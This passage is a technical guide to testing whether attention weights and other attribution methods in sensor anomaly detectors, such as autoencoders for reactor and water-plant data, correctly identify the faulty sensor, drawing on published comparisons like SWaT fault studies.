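Tests that insert a fault into one sensor of a normal recording can't fully distinguish weights that locate the fault from weights that explain the alarm, because the faulty sensor is the only possible cause of the rise in the score. The engineer should therefore also test false alarms, where no sensor is faulty, and faults of unequal size in different sensors. If one sensor is badly wrong and another only slightly wrong, equally raised weights locate both faults but don't reflect the cause of the alarm, which came almost entirely from the first sensor.

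### Normal weights and inserted faults

The normal record should come from windows that the network did not train on, sorted by operating mode. Overlap makes the record look larger than it is. Successive 20-second windows share 19 seconds, so 1,000 of them contain only about as much data as 51 windows that don't overlap.

With six sensors, some weight will often look unusual by chance. If the weights varied independently and followed a bell curve, at least one would be more than two standard deviations from its mean in about a quarter of normal windows. The engineer therefore needs a fixed rule for flagging a sensor, such as the largest rise above its normal mean in standard deviations. If the engineer doesn't know whether a fault raises or lowers the sensor's weight, they should choose the direction using one set of faults and test it on a different set. Trying both directions on the same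 faults and keeping the better one inflates the success rate.

The engineer can insert faults into copies of a normal recording, as Vasili and colleagues did, but should add stuck sensors, sudden drops, extra noise and false readings within the normal range to their drifts and raised readings. The faults should vary in size and length. Some should last longer than the window, because time-normalised weights can fade as a fault fills it. Since the start and end of each fault are known, the engineer can also score the time-level weights by counting the faulty seconds they miss and the healthy seconds they wrongly mark.

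Real failures are a useful guide to which faults to insert. In *Reconstruction-based stacked sparse auto-encoder for nonlinear industrial process fault diagnosis*, Weng, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe three from a power station's coal-grinding system. A clogged tube made a pressure reading drop suddenly, a damaged temperature sensor drifted until it failed, and a coal blockage changed eight readings at once. In simulated tests, the researchers falsified one to five of 16 variables at a time.

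Each sensor should be faulty equally often in the test. If half of the faults are in one sensor, weights that always flag that sensor will identify the faulty sensor half the time without responding to any fault. The engineer should report faults that raised no alarm separately, since there is no detection to explain.

Inserted faults probably make the weights look better than they are, because the rest of the plant doesn't react to them. In a running plant, a controller may respond to a false reading and change what the other sensors measure. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) points out that a sensor further along the process can respond so abruptly that a detector flags it before the sensor where the fault began. A few well-documented real faults are therefore worth adding to the test, even if there are too few for statistical analysis.

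### Retraining with equal weights and new random starts

To find out whether the detector needs unequal weights, the engineer retrains it with all of them fixed at the even share, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with text classifiers, and compares how well the two versions detect the inserted faults. Each version needs several runs because results vary with the random start. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to detect faults in a wood-planing machine from its sound. One run had an AUC of 0.916, but five runs from different random starts averaged 0.885, with a spread of 0.032. A difference of 0.03 between single runs with learned and equal weights could therefore easily be due to chance.

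If the detector finds faults just as well with equal attention weights, learned attention is unnecessary for detection. The original detector may still depend on its learned attention weights, though, and those weights may help locate faults.

Retraining the same design from several random seeds shows whether a rule for reading the attention weights holds for new copies. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that attention in text classifiers varied considerably between seeds, most of all on diabetes records, and that averaging the network's parameters during training reduced the variation.

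The engineer should compare which sensor each copy ranks first, because a correlation between whole rankings can hide disagreement at the top. If two copies rank six sensors identically except for swapping the top two, their Spearman rank correlation is still 0.94, although they would send a technician to different sensors. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found this problem in SHAP rankings of 47 features. They trained each model 100 times on different splits of the data, then compared the SHAP rankings of the first 20 copies across all 190 pairs. A linear model had the most stable ranking overall, with an average correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based models. But copies of the tree-based models agreed most on which five features came first.

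Some disagreement is unavoidable when sensors nearly duplicate one another, as neutron counts and neutron flux do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can describe a single model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order half the time. The paper recommends averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. An engineer can apply the advice on ties by counting either of two near-duplicate sensors as correct. Averaging is less suitable for explaining an alarm, because a single model raised it.

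### Erasing and shuffling weights

In the erasure test, the engineer sets the flagged sensor's attention weight to zero, rescales the other weights and runs the rest of the detector. The engineer should then compare the result with that of erasing another weight chosen at random, as in Serrano and Smith's tests. Joshi and Hauskrecht compare with erasing the smallest weights instead, which makes the test easier to pass.

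The result to record is the change in the anomaly score, since a large change in the reconstruction may not affect the alarm. If a reading is 0.9 and its reconstruction moves from 0.8 to 1.0, the squared error is 0.01 both before and after. In general, if a reconstruction is off by e and the erasure shifts it further in the same direction by d, the squared error changes by

(e + d)² − e² = 2ed + d²

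A shift of 0.02 therefore adds only 0.0012 to the score where the error was 0.02, but 0.0204 where it was 0.5. The engineer should count both rises and falls in the score as influence, and note whether the score drops below the alarm threshold.

Shuffling the weights among the sensors tests all the weights together. With six sensors, there are only 720 possible orders, so the engineer can try every one. The test is not very informative when the weights are almost equal, because shuffling them then changes almost nothing.

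Both tests can give the decoder a mixture unlike any it received in training, and the score may change for that reason alone. A test that uses the clean copy of the recording is less likely to cause this problem. The engineer keeps the faulty readings but substitutes the attention weights that the network computed for the same window without the fault. If the score stays about the same, the weights' response to the fault contributed little to the alarm. The sensor's readings may still have caused the alarm through another route, which only a replacement test can reveal.

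### Replacing a sensor's readings

A replacement test changes the input instead of the weights. The engineer replaces the flagged sensor's readings with normal values, runs the whole detector again and records how far the anomaly score falls. The engineer then repeats the test on other sensors for comparison, because replacing a healthy sensor's readings can also lower the score. With six sensors, it is easy to test all the others. In a plant with hundreds, a random selection is enough.

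Balfaqih and Arief ran a test of this kind on models that predict whether a shipment travels by air or by surface. Setting each of the five features with the highest SHAP values to its average changed the predicted probability by a mean of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. But 43 of the 47 features can only be 0 or 1, so a real shipment never has the average value for those features. When they drew the replacements from real shipments instead, the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points. Repeating the test with a second kind of replacement value is a good check for sensor data too.

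When several sensors fail together, replacing the readings from any one of them may not end the alarm. Weng and colleagues therefore search for a small set of variables, all of them necessary, whose replacement brings the score below the threshold. They have to limit the set's size because adding another variable never raises the score if the replacement values are the best possible. For the same reason, an engineer should compare flagged sets with random sets of the same size.

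### Choosing the replacement values

The main hazard is that a replacement reading can be abnormal given the other sensors' readings. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, about whom it has learned nothing. In the paper's simulations, when two features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling forced random forests and neural networks to extrapolate in this way, which made the two features look more important than three others with the same true effect.

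Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this problem because they are designed to give unusual combinations a high score. Suppose three monitors, A, B and C, follow the reactor's power and normally agree, with a long-term average of 0.5. At high power, B and C correctly read 0.9, while A is stuck at 0.5. A toy autoencoder that reconstructs each reading as the average of all three gives an anomaly score of 0.107. The table shows how far the score falls when the engineer replaces one monitor's reading.

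| Replacement value | Fall for A (faulty) | Fall for B | Fall for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the other two monitors | 0.107 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Correct reading, 0.9 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing A with the long-term average misses the fault completely because A is stuck at exactly that value. Replacing B with 0.5 doesn't help either, because it creates a new disagreement with C.

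For inserted faults, the best replacement is the original reading from the clean copy. A real alarm has no clean copy, so the engineer has to estimate what the sensor should have read, for example by predicting it from the other sensors. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) first convert each feature to a standard bell-curve scale, then predict the feature from the others and add a prediction error taken from another record. The conversion keeps every replacement within the range of values in the data.

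But *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that replacing a feature with a value predicted from the others changes what the test measures. The test then measures only what a sensor adds beyond the rest. If two sensors share a faulty power supply and give the same false reading, each one's error can be predicted from the other, so replacing either one leaves the detector's output unchanged.

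Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, also doubt that anyone can estimate such predictions realistically once some of the readings are abnormal. Their alternative is to search for the replacement y that gives the lowest anomaly score while staying close to the original reading x. For one sensor, the search minimises

anomaly score with y in place of x + γ (y − x)² / x²

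A larger γ keeps y closer to x, and in their tests values between 0.001 and 0.1 gave similar results. Autoencoders can reconstruct some highly abnormal inputs well, and without the penalty the search might find one of them. If the readings run from 0 to 1, the engineer should divide by the sensor's normal variance instead of x², because x² is zero for a sensor stuck at its minimum.

Their experiments show how much the choice of replacement can matter. They altered one feature of a normal record by one to two standard deviations and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a method always ranks the altered feature first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. On computer-intrusion data with ten features, kernel SHAP scored 0.30 when it took replacements from the same eight typical records for every alarm, and 0.85 when it took them from the eight normal records most similar to the record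 being explained. With their own replacements, chosen to minimise the anomaly score, Takeishi and Kawahara reached 0.87.

### A faithfulness score based on the detector's own reconstruction

An autoencoder reconstructs every reading, and the reconstruction can serve as a replacement for the original. In January 2026, Elrashid and colleagues used these replacements to score explanations of alarms. They converted 7,562 ten-second sound recordings of the wood planer into grids of 80 frequency bands by about 400 moments. The 4,327 training recordings were all normal, and the 3,235 test recordings included 105 with broken, stuck or uneven boards.

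They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one, which learned to fill in small patches that they had hidden from it. They then applied six attribution methods to each, including a plain map of the reconstruction errors, integrated gradients and other gradient methods. Each method highlighted some moments of a recording. The researchers replaced the sound at those moments with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the altered recording through the same autoencoder and calculated

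faithfulness = max(1 − E₂ / E₁, 0)

Here E₁ is the reconstruction error of the original recording and E₂ is the error of the altered one. If the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.75. If it stays the same or rises, the score is 0.

The masked autoencoder's explanations scored higher than the ordinary one's for every method, and its error map scored highest when the researchers replaced only the few most abnormal moments. To measure plausibility, they also compared the highlighted moments with intervals that people had marked as abnormal in 46 recordings. The best F-score was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder and 0.55 for the ordinary one. One version of the faithfulness test mixes faithfulness with plausibility, because the researchers replaced only the one-second segments that overlapped with the human markings.

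The way the faithfulness score is calculated also favours error maps. If the second reconstruction is the same as the first, the replaced moments have no error left, and the score equals their share of the original error. Choosing the moments with the largest errors then gives the highest possible score. The study included neither attention weights nor randomly chosen moments, so an engineer who uses the score on a sensor detector should add a comparison with randomly chosen moments.

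A reconstruction can also be a poor estimate of the normal reading, because the fault influences it. In the earlier A-B-C example with A at fault, A's reconstruction is 2.2, although its normal reading is 1. Replacing A's reading with its reconstruction gives a faithfulness of 0.64, and doing the same for healthy B gives 0.31. A correctly scores higher than B, but the scores would have been 1 and 0 if the replacements had been the normal readings.

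### From results to verdicts: an invented example

Suppose an engineer tests a six-sensor detector with 60 single-sensor faults, ten in each sensor, and all 60 raise an alarm. Guessing would identify the faulty sensor about 10 times. The attention weights identify it 41 times, or 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 80%. The weights therefore carry information about which sensor is faulty. The interval assumes that the faults are independent tests, so it would be too narrow if the engineer had inserted them all into the same few minutes of data.

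Whether the weights are worth using depends on the alternative, such as picking the sensor with the largest reconstruction error. Suppose that sensor is the faulty one 52 times out of 60.

| | Error ranking right | Error ranking wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention right | 37 | 4 |
| Attention wrong | 15 | 4 |

Only the error ranking is right for 15 faults, and only attention is right for 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The engineer should rank sensors by error and check whether the four faults that only attention located have something in common, such as being slow drifts. If the error ranking had been right only 30 times, attention would be the better guide.

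The error ranking may have an unfair advantage in this comparison. Takeishi and Kawahara altered features independently of the rest of the data in some of their tests, and they suggest that this is why error rankings did well there. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives cases from a set of car data in which an inserted anomaly caused the largest error in a feature that had not been altered.

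Suppose that four retrained copies of the detector flag the right sensor 39, 14, 8 and 2 times. The original's score of 41 is still valid, but only for that copy and not for the design in general, so the engineer would have to repeat the test after every retraining. The score of 2 is far below chance, which suggests that faulty sensors lose weight in that copy instead of gaining it. Testing the copy on a new set of faults could confirm this.

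These counts don't establish that the weights explain the alarms. Suppose the engineer tests this on 30 false alarms. Replacing the flagged sensor's readings lowers the score more than replacing any other sensor's in only 7 of them, compared with 5 expected by chance. Erasing the flagged sensor's weight changes the score by 1%, about the same as erasing a random weight. The engineer could then tell operators that this detector's weights give a fairly good first guess at which sensor has failed, but should not present them as the reason for the alarm.

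## Other ways to name the sensor, and how accurate they are

Several detectors with attention don't use their attention weights to identify the faulty sensor. ACLAE-DT, an autoencoder with attention for industrial time series, uses reconstruction errors instead. According to Shimillas and colleagues, SARAD does too, although its attention weights compare sensors. The Purdue group that built the reactor detector used SHAP values in its August 2025 paper on replayed readings. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these alternatives on far more faults than they have for attention weights.

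### How each method works on an anomaly score

Take again the toy autoencoder that stores only the average of two sensors, with A wrongly reading 3 instead of 1 and B correctly reading 1. For readings a and b, each reconstruction is (a + b)/2, so the anomaly score is

S = (a − b)² / 2

which equals 2 here. Both squared errors are 1, so ranking by reconstruction error gives a tie.

The gradient of the score is 2 for A's reading and −2 for B's. One common version of a saliency map multiplies the gradient by the reading, which gives 6 for A and −2 for B and puts A first. But if A had failed by dropping to 0, its product would be 0 and B's would be 1, which would put B first. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual readings.

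SHAP switches the sensors from baseline to actual readings one at a time and averages each sensor's effect over every possible order. If both sensors have a baseline of 1, switching A raises the score from 0 to 2 whether A is switched first or second, and switching B changes nothing. Counterfactual replacement is the replacement test described earlier.

| Method | A (faulty) | B (healthy) |
|---|---|---|
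| Squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times reading | 6 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP or replacement, baseline of 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The same three methods, baseline of 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the baseline. If both sensors read 3 at full power and the engineer takes the baseline from a full-power run, all three methods assign the whole score to the healthy sensor.

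### A comparison on 156 labelled faults

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) is the largest comparison. It uses 43 labelled faults from SWaT and 24 from WADI, the two water systems mentioned earlier, and 89 from a simulated chemical process. Each fault affects one known component, which is a sensor or an actuator such as a valve or pump. When several components were faulty at once, the researchers counted each as a separate fault.

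They tested five detectors. Two of them, AR and PASAD, are statistical and model each component separately. AR forecasts a component from its past values, and PASAD measures how far a signal departs from its normal pattern. The other three are neural networks (a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM) that forecast all the components from the previous 50 time steps. The networks raise an alarm when the average squared error passes a threshold, much as an autoencoder does, though none of them is an autoencoder.

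The main measure is the average rank, which is the faulty component's place in the ranking divided by the number of components, averaged over the faults. Lower is better, and a random ranking would score about 0.5. The table shows how error ranking did when each detector first raised an alarm.

| Detector | Faults detected | Faulty component first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
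| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even the best average rank, 0.141, corresponds to about seventh place among SWaT's 51 components. Earlier studies reported much better results for error ranking, but one tested it on only ten faults and another on two. The statistical detectors probably did worst because they can't account for relations between components. When the rest of the plant reacts to a fault, they treat each reaction as a separate anomaly.

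Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods to these detectors. Four use gradients: saliency maps, integrated gradients, and two variants, one that averages over noise and one that averages over several baselines. The fifth is counterfactual replacement. The other three, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, alter the input many times and fit a simpler model to the results. They need a single output to explain, so the researchers applied them to the forecast with the largest error instead of the whole anomaly score.

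A preliminary test narrowed the eight methods to saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA. The researchers altered one component's input readings by two standard deviations but left the values the network had to forecast unchanged. For the convolutional network on SWaT data, the altered component's average rank was 2.6 with saliency maps or SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with error ranking. This put error ranking at a disadvantage, because the altered readings were never compared with a forecast. Integrated gradients did no better than the simple saliency map, perhaps because no single baseline represents normal operation in a plant.

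### Why the timing matters

The order reversed on the labelled faults. The next table gives average ranks for the convolutional network, GRU and LSTM, in that order. The middle column uses an input window that ends when the alarm sounds, and the last column uses one that begins when the fault begins.

| Method | At the alarm | From the start of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.187, 0.141, 0.171 | 0.164, 0.146, 0.177 |
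| Saliency map | 0.257, 0.221, 0.248 | 0.164, 0.150, 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224, 0.193, 0.214 | 0.167, 0.139, 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246, 0.242, 0.236 | 0.112, 0.083, 0.107 |

At the alarm, error ranking beat every other method on all three networks. When the window began at the start of the fault, LEMNA was clearly the best. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods in general outperform error ranking with that window, but saliency maps and SHAP did only about as well as error ranking.

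The alarm often comes when attribution is difficult. About half of the convolutional network's detections came within 50 time steps of the start of the fault, when the input window still held some normal readings. Most of the others came after 100 steps or more, when the rest of the plant had already reacted. A window that starts with the fault avoids both problems, but an operator would have to estimate the start time from stored data.

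These results may not carry over exactly to autoencoders. When a fault begins, a forecasting network's input contains only earlier, normal readings, so its forecasts are still sound and the error falls mainly on the faulty component. An autoencoder's input includes the faulty reading from the first second, so the error can spread to healthy sensors immediately. Error ranking might therefore do worse on an autoencoder at the start of a fault, while attribution methods would have a faulty input to find sooner.

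When the window was placed at the start of the fault, LEMNA also worked on faults the networks had missed. Its average rank for these faults was 0.106 to 0.136, compared with 0.334 to 0.379 for error ranking. An engineer who learns of a fault from another source could therefore still use the detector to help locate it.

### Kinds of fault

Accuracy also depended on which component failed. These figures are ranges over the three networks, with the window placed at the start of the fault.

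| Faulty component | Error ranking | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.152 to 0.162 | 0.084 to 0.085 |
| Actuator with continuous values | 0.306 to 0.385 | 0.034 |
| Actuator with a few fixed states | 0.330 to 0.361 | 0.248 to 0.291 |

No method did well on components such as valves that are either open or closed, probably because the networks treat those states as ordinary numbers. Every method had more trouble locating small faults than large ones. LEMNA's average rank worsened from about 0.07 for single faults to about 0.25 when several components were faulty at once.

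LEMNA was much less accurate on gradual faults. Fung and colleagues simulated sensors that jumped to a false value and sensors that drifted there slowly, and compared five cases that all three networks detected. The convolutional network took an average of 200 seconds to detect the jumps and 1,232 seconds to detect the drifts. Depending on the network, LEMNA's average rank was 0.07 to 0.12 for the jumps and 0.47 to 0.63 for the drifts, which is no better than chance. Error ranking stayed at 0.15 or below. Five cases is a small sample, but the difference is large, and real sensors often fail by drifting slowly.

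### Combining methods

Since the methods fail on different faults, Fung and colleagues averaged three of them, after putting their scores on a common scale:

sensor: error + saliency + LEMNA

actuator: error + 2.5 × saliency + 2.5 × LEMNA

The combination located faults better than any single method at most of the times they tested, whether measured from the start of the fault or from the alarm. It did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. They chose the weight of 2.5 using the same faults they report results on, so it may suit other plants less well. However, an equal-weight average also did better than the individual methods.

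They asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful such imperfect rankings would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of ten components scored 4.29 if it omitted the faulty one 5% of the time, 2.86 at 20%, and 1.57 at 40%. Ranking by error at the alarm left the faulty component out of the top ten for 28% to 34% of the faults that the neural networks detected, so these respondents would probably find it only slightly useful.

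### Replacements that fit the other sensors

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, address the problem of choosing a baseline. Their method scores each sensor in four steps:

1. Set that sensor aside and look at how all the others behave in the alarm window.
2. Find the three normal windows in which the others behaved most similarly.
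3. Copy the sensor's readings from each of these windows into the alarm window.
4. Run the detector on each altered window and average the fall in the anomaly score.

If the other monitors show that a reactor is at high power, the replacement should come from another period of high power. The method finds similar windows by comparing compressed versions of them. One variant compresses the windows with a separate autoencoder and the other with UMAP, which places similar windows close together on a map.

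Mishra and colleagues prove a limit on how much ordinary and conditional replacement can differ. The limit is the detector's sensitivity to the sensor multiplied by the distance between the sensor's overall range of normal behaviour and its normal behaviour given the other sensors. This shows when the choice of replacement can matter, but not which one locates faults better.

The metric was top-3 recall, the share of a fault's labelled components that appear among the three highest-ranked. A random ranking would score 3/51 on average on SWaT and 3/10 on MSDS, a 10-variable dataset from a computer cluster.

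| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.196 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.311 |
| AERCA, which learns which series help to predict others | 0.290 | 0.455 | 0.908 |
| ShaTS, a version of SHAP for time series | 0.393 | 0.601 | 0.915 |
| Conditional attribution, autoencoder code | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.948 |
| Conditional attribution, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.638 | 0.956 |

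KernelSHAP did no better than chance. The cause may be its replacement values more than SHAP itself, since Takeishi and Kawahara got much better results with the same method when they drew the replacements from similar records.

The average recall of 0.537 combines mostly all-or-nothing results. Of the 36 SWaT faults, conditional attribution put every labelled component in the top three for 17, only some of them for five, and none for 14. The detector was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each window as a probability distribution. With an ordinary autoencoder, top-3 recall was 0.425. Longer windows also lowered recall, from 0.592 with five time steps to 0.287 with 500.

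The method can be unreliable when it scores a healthy sensor, because the other sensors then include the faulty one and may not match any normal window well. It also takes about 22 seconds per SWaT window, which is acceptable for investigating an alarm but too slow for scoring every second of data. Mishra and colleagues also applied it to a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that it identified the right groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they examined, though the paper includes no count.

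The study's main omission is error ranking. In Koistinen and colleagues' work on SWaT, the three largest errors included a labelled component in 15 of the 20 faults that their detector caught. Conditional attribution's top three included one in 22 of 36 faults. The detectors and the selection of faults differ, so this doesn't show that error ranking is better, but it did well enough that the study should have included it.

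### Following an error back to its source

Instead of replacing readings, Shimillas and colleagues correct the error ranking for the way errors spread. For their low-rank transformer, published in February 2026, they calculate how strongly each input series i contributes to each reconstructed series j. They call this number Cᵢⱼ and score series i as

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × (squared error of series j)

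A series therefore scores highly if the reconstructions it contributes to most have large errors. The contributions are calculated from the network's fixed parameters and exclude the attention weights, which apply to time steps and are the same for every series.

Because the contributions are the same in every window, they can bias the ranking towards one sensor. The toy autoencoder with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is an extreme case. Sensor A contributes 0.6 to every reconstruction, so it gets 0.6 times the total error and ranks first whichever sensor fails. This corrects the error ranking when A is faulty but makes it wrong when C is. A real transformer has a different set of contributions for each series, which should make the method better at telling sensors apart.

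On SMD, a dataset of 38 measurements from internet servers, the new method had a hit rate of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for SARAD's error ranking. If n series are truly faulty, the hit rate is the share of the n top-ranked series that are truly faulty. On MSDS, the new method scored 0.30 and AERCA scored 0.33. The comparison doesn't include an error ranking from the low-rank transformer itself, so the gain on SMD could come from a better network rather than the correction.

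In *Transformer-based Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Localization* (Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues, 2025), the same group had used masking. They first showed that an anomaly in one series could distort a transformer's reconstruction of another series that was completely uncorrelated with it. Their method hides one series at a time and measures how the total error changes from E to E⁽ⁱ⁾. The score for series i is

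[(E⁽ⁱ⁾ − E)² + Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| (E⁽ʲ⁾ − E)²] / Σⱼ (E⁽ʲ⁾ − E)²

where wᵢⱼ is the correlation between series i and j, and the sum in the numerator leaves out i itself. The second term raises the scores of series that are correlated with the source, so that any false alarms tend to fall on related series. Squaring the change has a drawback, because hiding a healthy series that the network needs can raise the error, and the formula treats a rise the same as a fall. A second step corrects some of the choices by comparing each series' variance, trend and other statistics before and during the anomaly.

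On a dataset of 19 server measurements, this method's F1 score for individual time steps was 0.96. DAEMON, which uses integrated gradients, scored 0.62, and OmniAnomaly, which ranks errors, scored 0.52. On SMD, the scores were closer, at 0.73, 0.68 and 0.56. But the researchers set the method's main threshold using the true number of faulty series, which an operator wouldn't know. The other methods seem to have used this number too, since their precision and recall are identical, as happens when a method flags exactly as many series as are faulty. The comparison may therefore be fair, but all the scores are probably higher than an operator would get in practice.

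Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. In the tests of the low-rank transformer, every method had a hit rate below 0.05 on SWaT, where a random guess of one series would be right about 2% of the time. AERCA's hit rate was 0.013 in those tests, but Mishra and colleagues report a top-3 recall of 0.290 for AERCA on the same plant. Part of the gap arises because top-3 recall allows three guesses. The low-rank transformer's tests also scored each time step separately, after averaging the data over each minute. An engineer should therefore rely on comparisons within one study, or run the methods side by side on the same detector.

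### The objection that single-input scores miss dependencies

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that giving each input its own score misrepresents time series models, because what matters in them is how variables influence one another. It also argues that common methods can't tell a direct influence from one that passes through another variable. The paper concerns forecasting models and tests eight methods on very small examples.

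In the first example, x₂ depends on x₁ plus noise, and the model uses only x₂. A correct method should give x₁ a score of zero, since x₁ affects the forecast only through x₂. Six of the eight methods did, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, and a seventh gave it just 0.01. These results don't support the general claim that such methods confuse direct and indirect influence.

All eight methods failed the second example. There x₂ is always exactly δ times x₁, and the researchers compare two models:

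f₁ = βx₂

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The extra term is always zero on these data, so the models make identical forecasts. Under the paper's criterion, any explanation must treat them identically, but every method gave x₁ a non-zero score for f₃.

For an anomaly detector, that requirement would be a mistake if all the data were normal. The extra term measures whether two variables still have their usual relation, which a detector has to check. In the two-sensor toy autoencoder, the whole anomaly score is such a term, (a − b)²/2. It is always zero on normal data, so the requirement would give the autoencoder the same explanation as a detector that never raises an alarm. However, the paper defines the requirement over the data a model receives in use. If those data include faults, f₁ and f₃ no longer agree, and the objection no longer applies.

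Part of the criticism does apply to detectors. When A reads 3 and B reads 1, the score shows only that they disagree. Changing either A to 1 or B to 3 ends the alarm. A single score for each sensor hides this ambiguity, and only further evidence, such as a third related sensor or knowledge of the plant's operating state, can resolve it. According to the paper, methods that fill in plausible values, such as Tonekaboni and colleagues' FIT, come closest to meeting its requirements. Conditional attribution follows the same principle.

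### What to use when

Immediately after an alarm, ranking sensors by reconstruction error is the best starting point. It needs no extra computation, and no other single method did better at that moment in Fung and colleagues' tests. The display should list several sensors, since the faulty one ranked first in fewer than 40% of cases.

If the operator can wait, combining the error ranking with a saliency map and LEMNA is likely to be more accurate. The best delay of 25 to 50 seconds applies to networks with a 50-step input, so an engineer would have to insert faults to find the right delay for another detector.

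When investigating after the event, the engineer can estimate from stored data when the trouble began and start the window there. The evidence is strongest for LEMNA, unless the fault is a slow drift, for which error ranking is safer. Conditional replacement is also worth trying if the archive of normal data covers every operating mode. With six sensors and three replacements each, it takes only 18 extra runs of the detector. For valves and pumps with fixed states, none of the methods is reliable, and a record of the commands sent to them may be more useful.

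None of these comparisons ranked sensors by attention weight, so only the tests described earlier can show how attention weights compare with these methods on a given detector. Even if the weights do worse than error ranking overall, they could still be worth adding to the average if they find some faults that the other methods miss.
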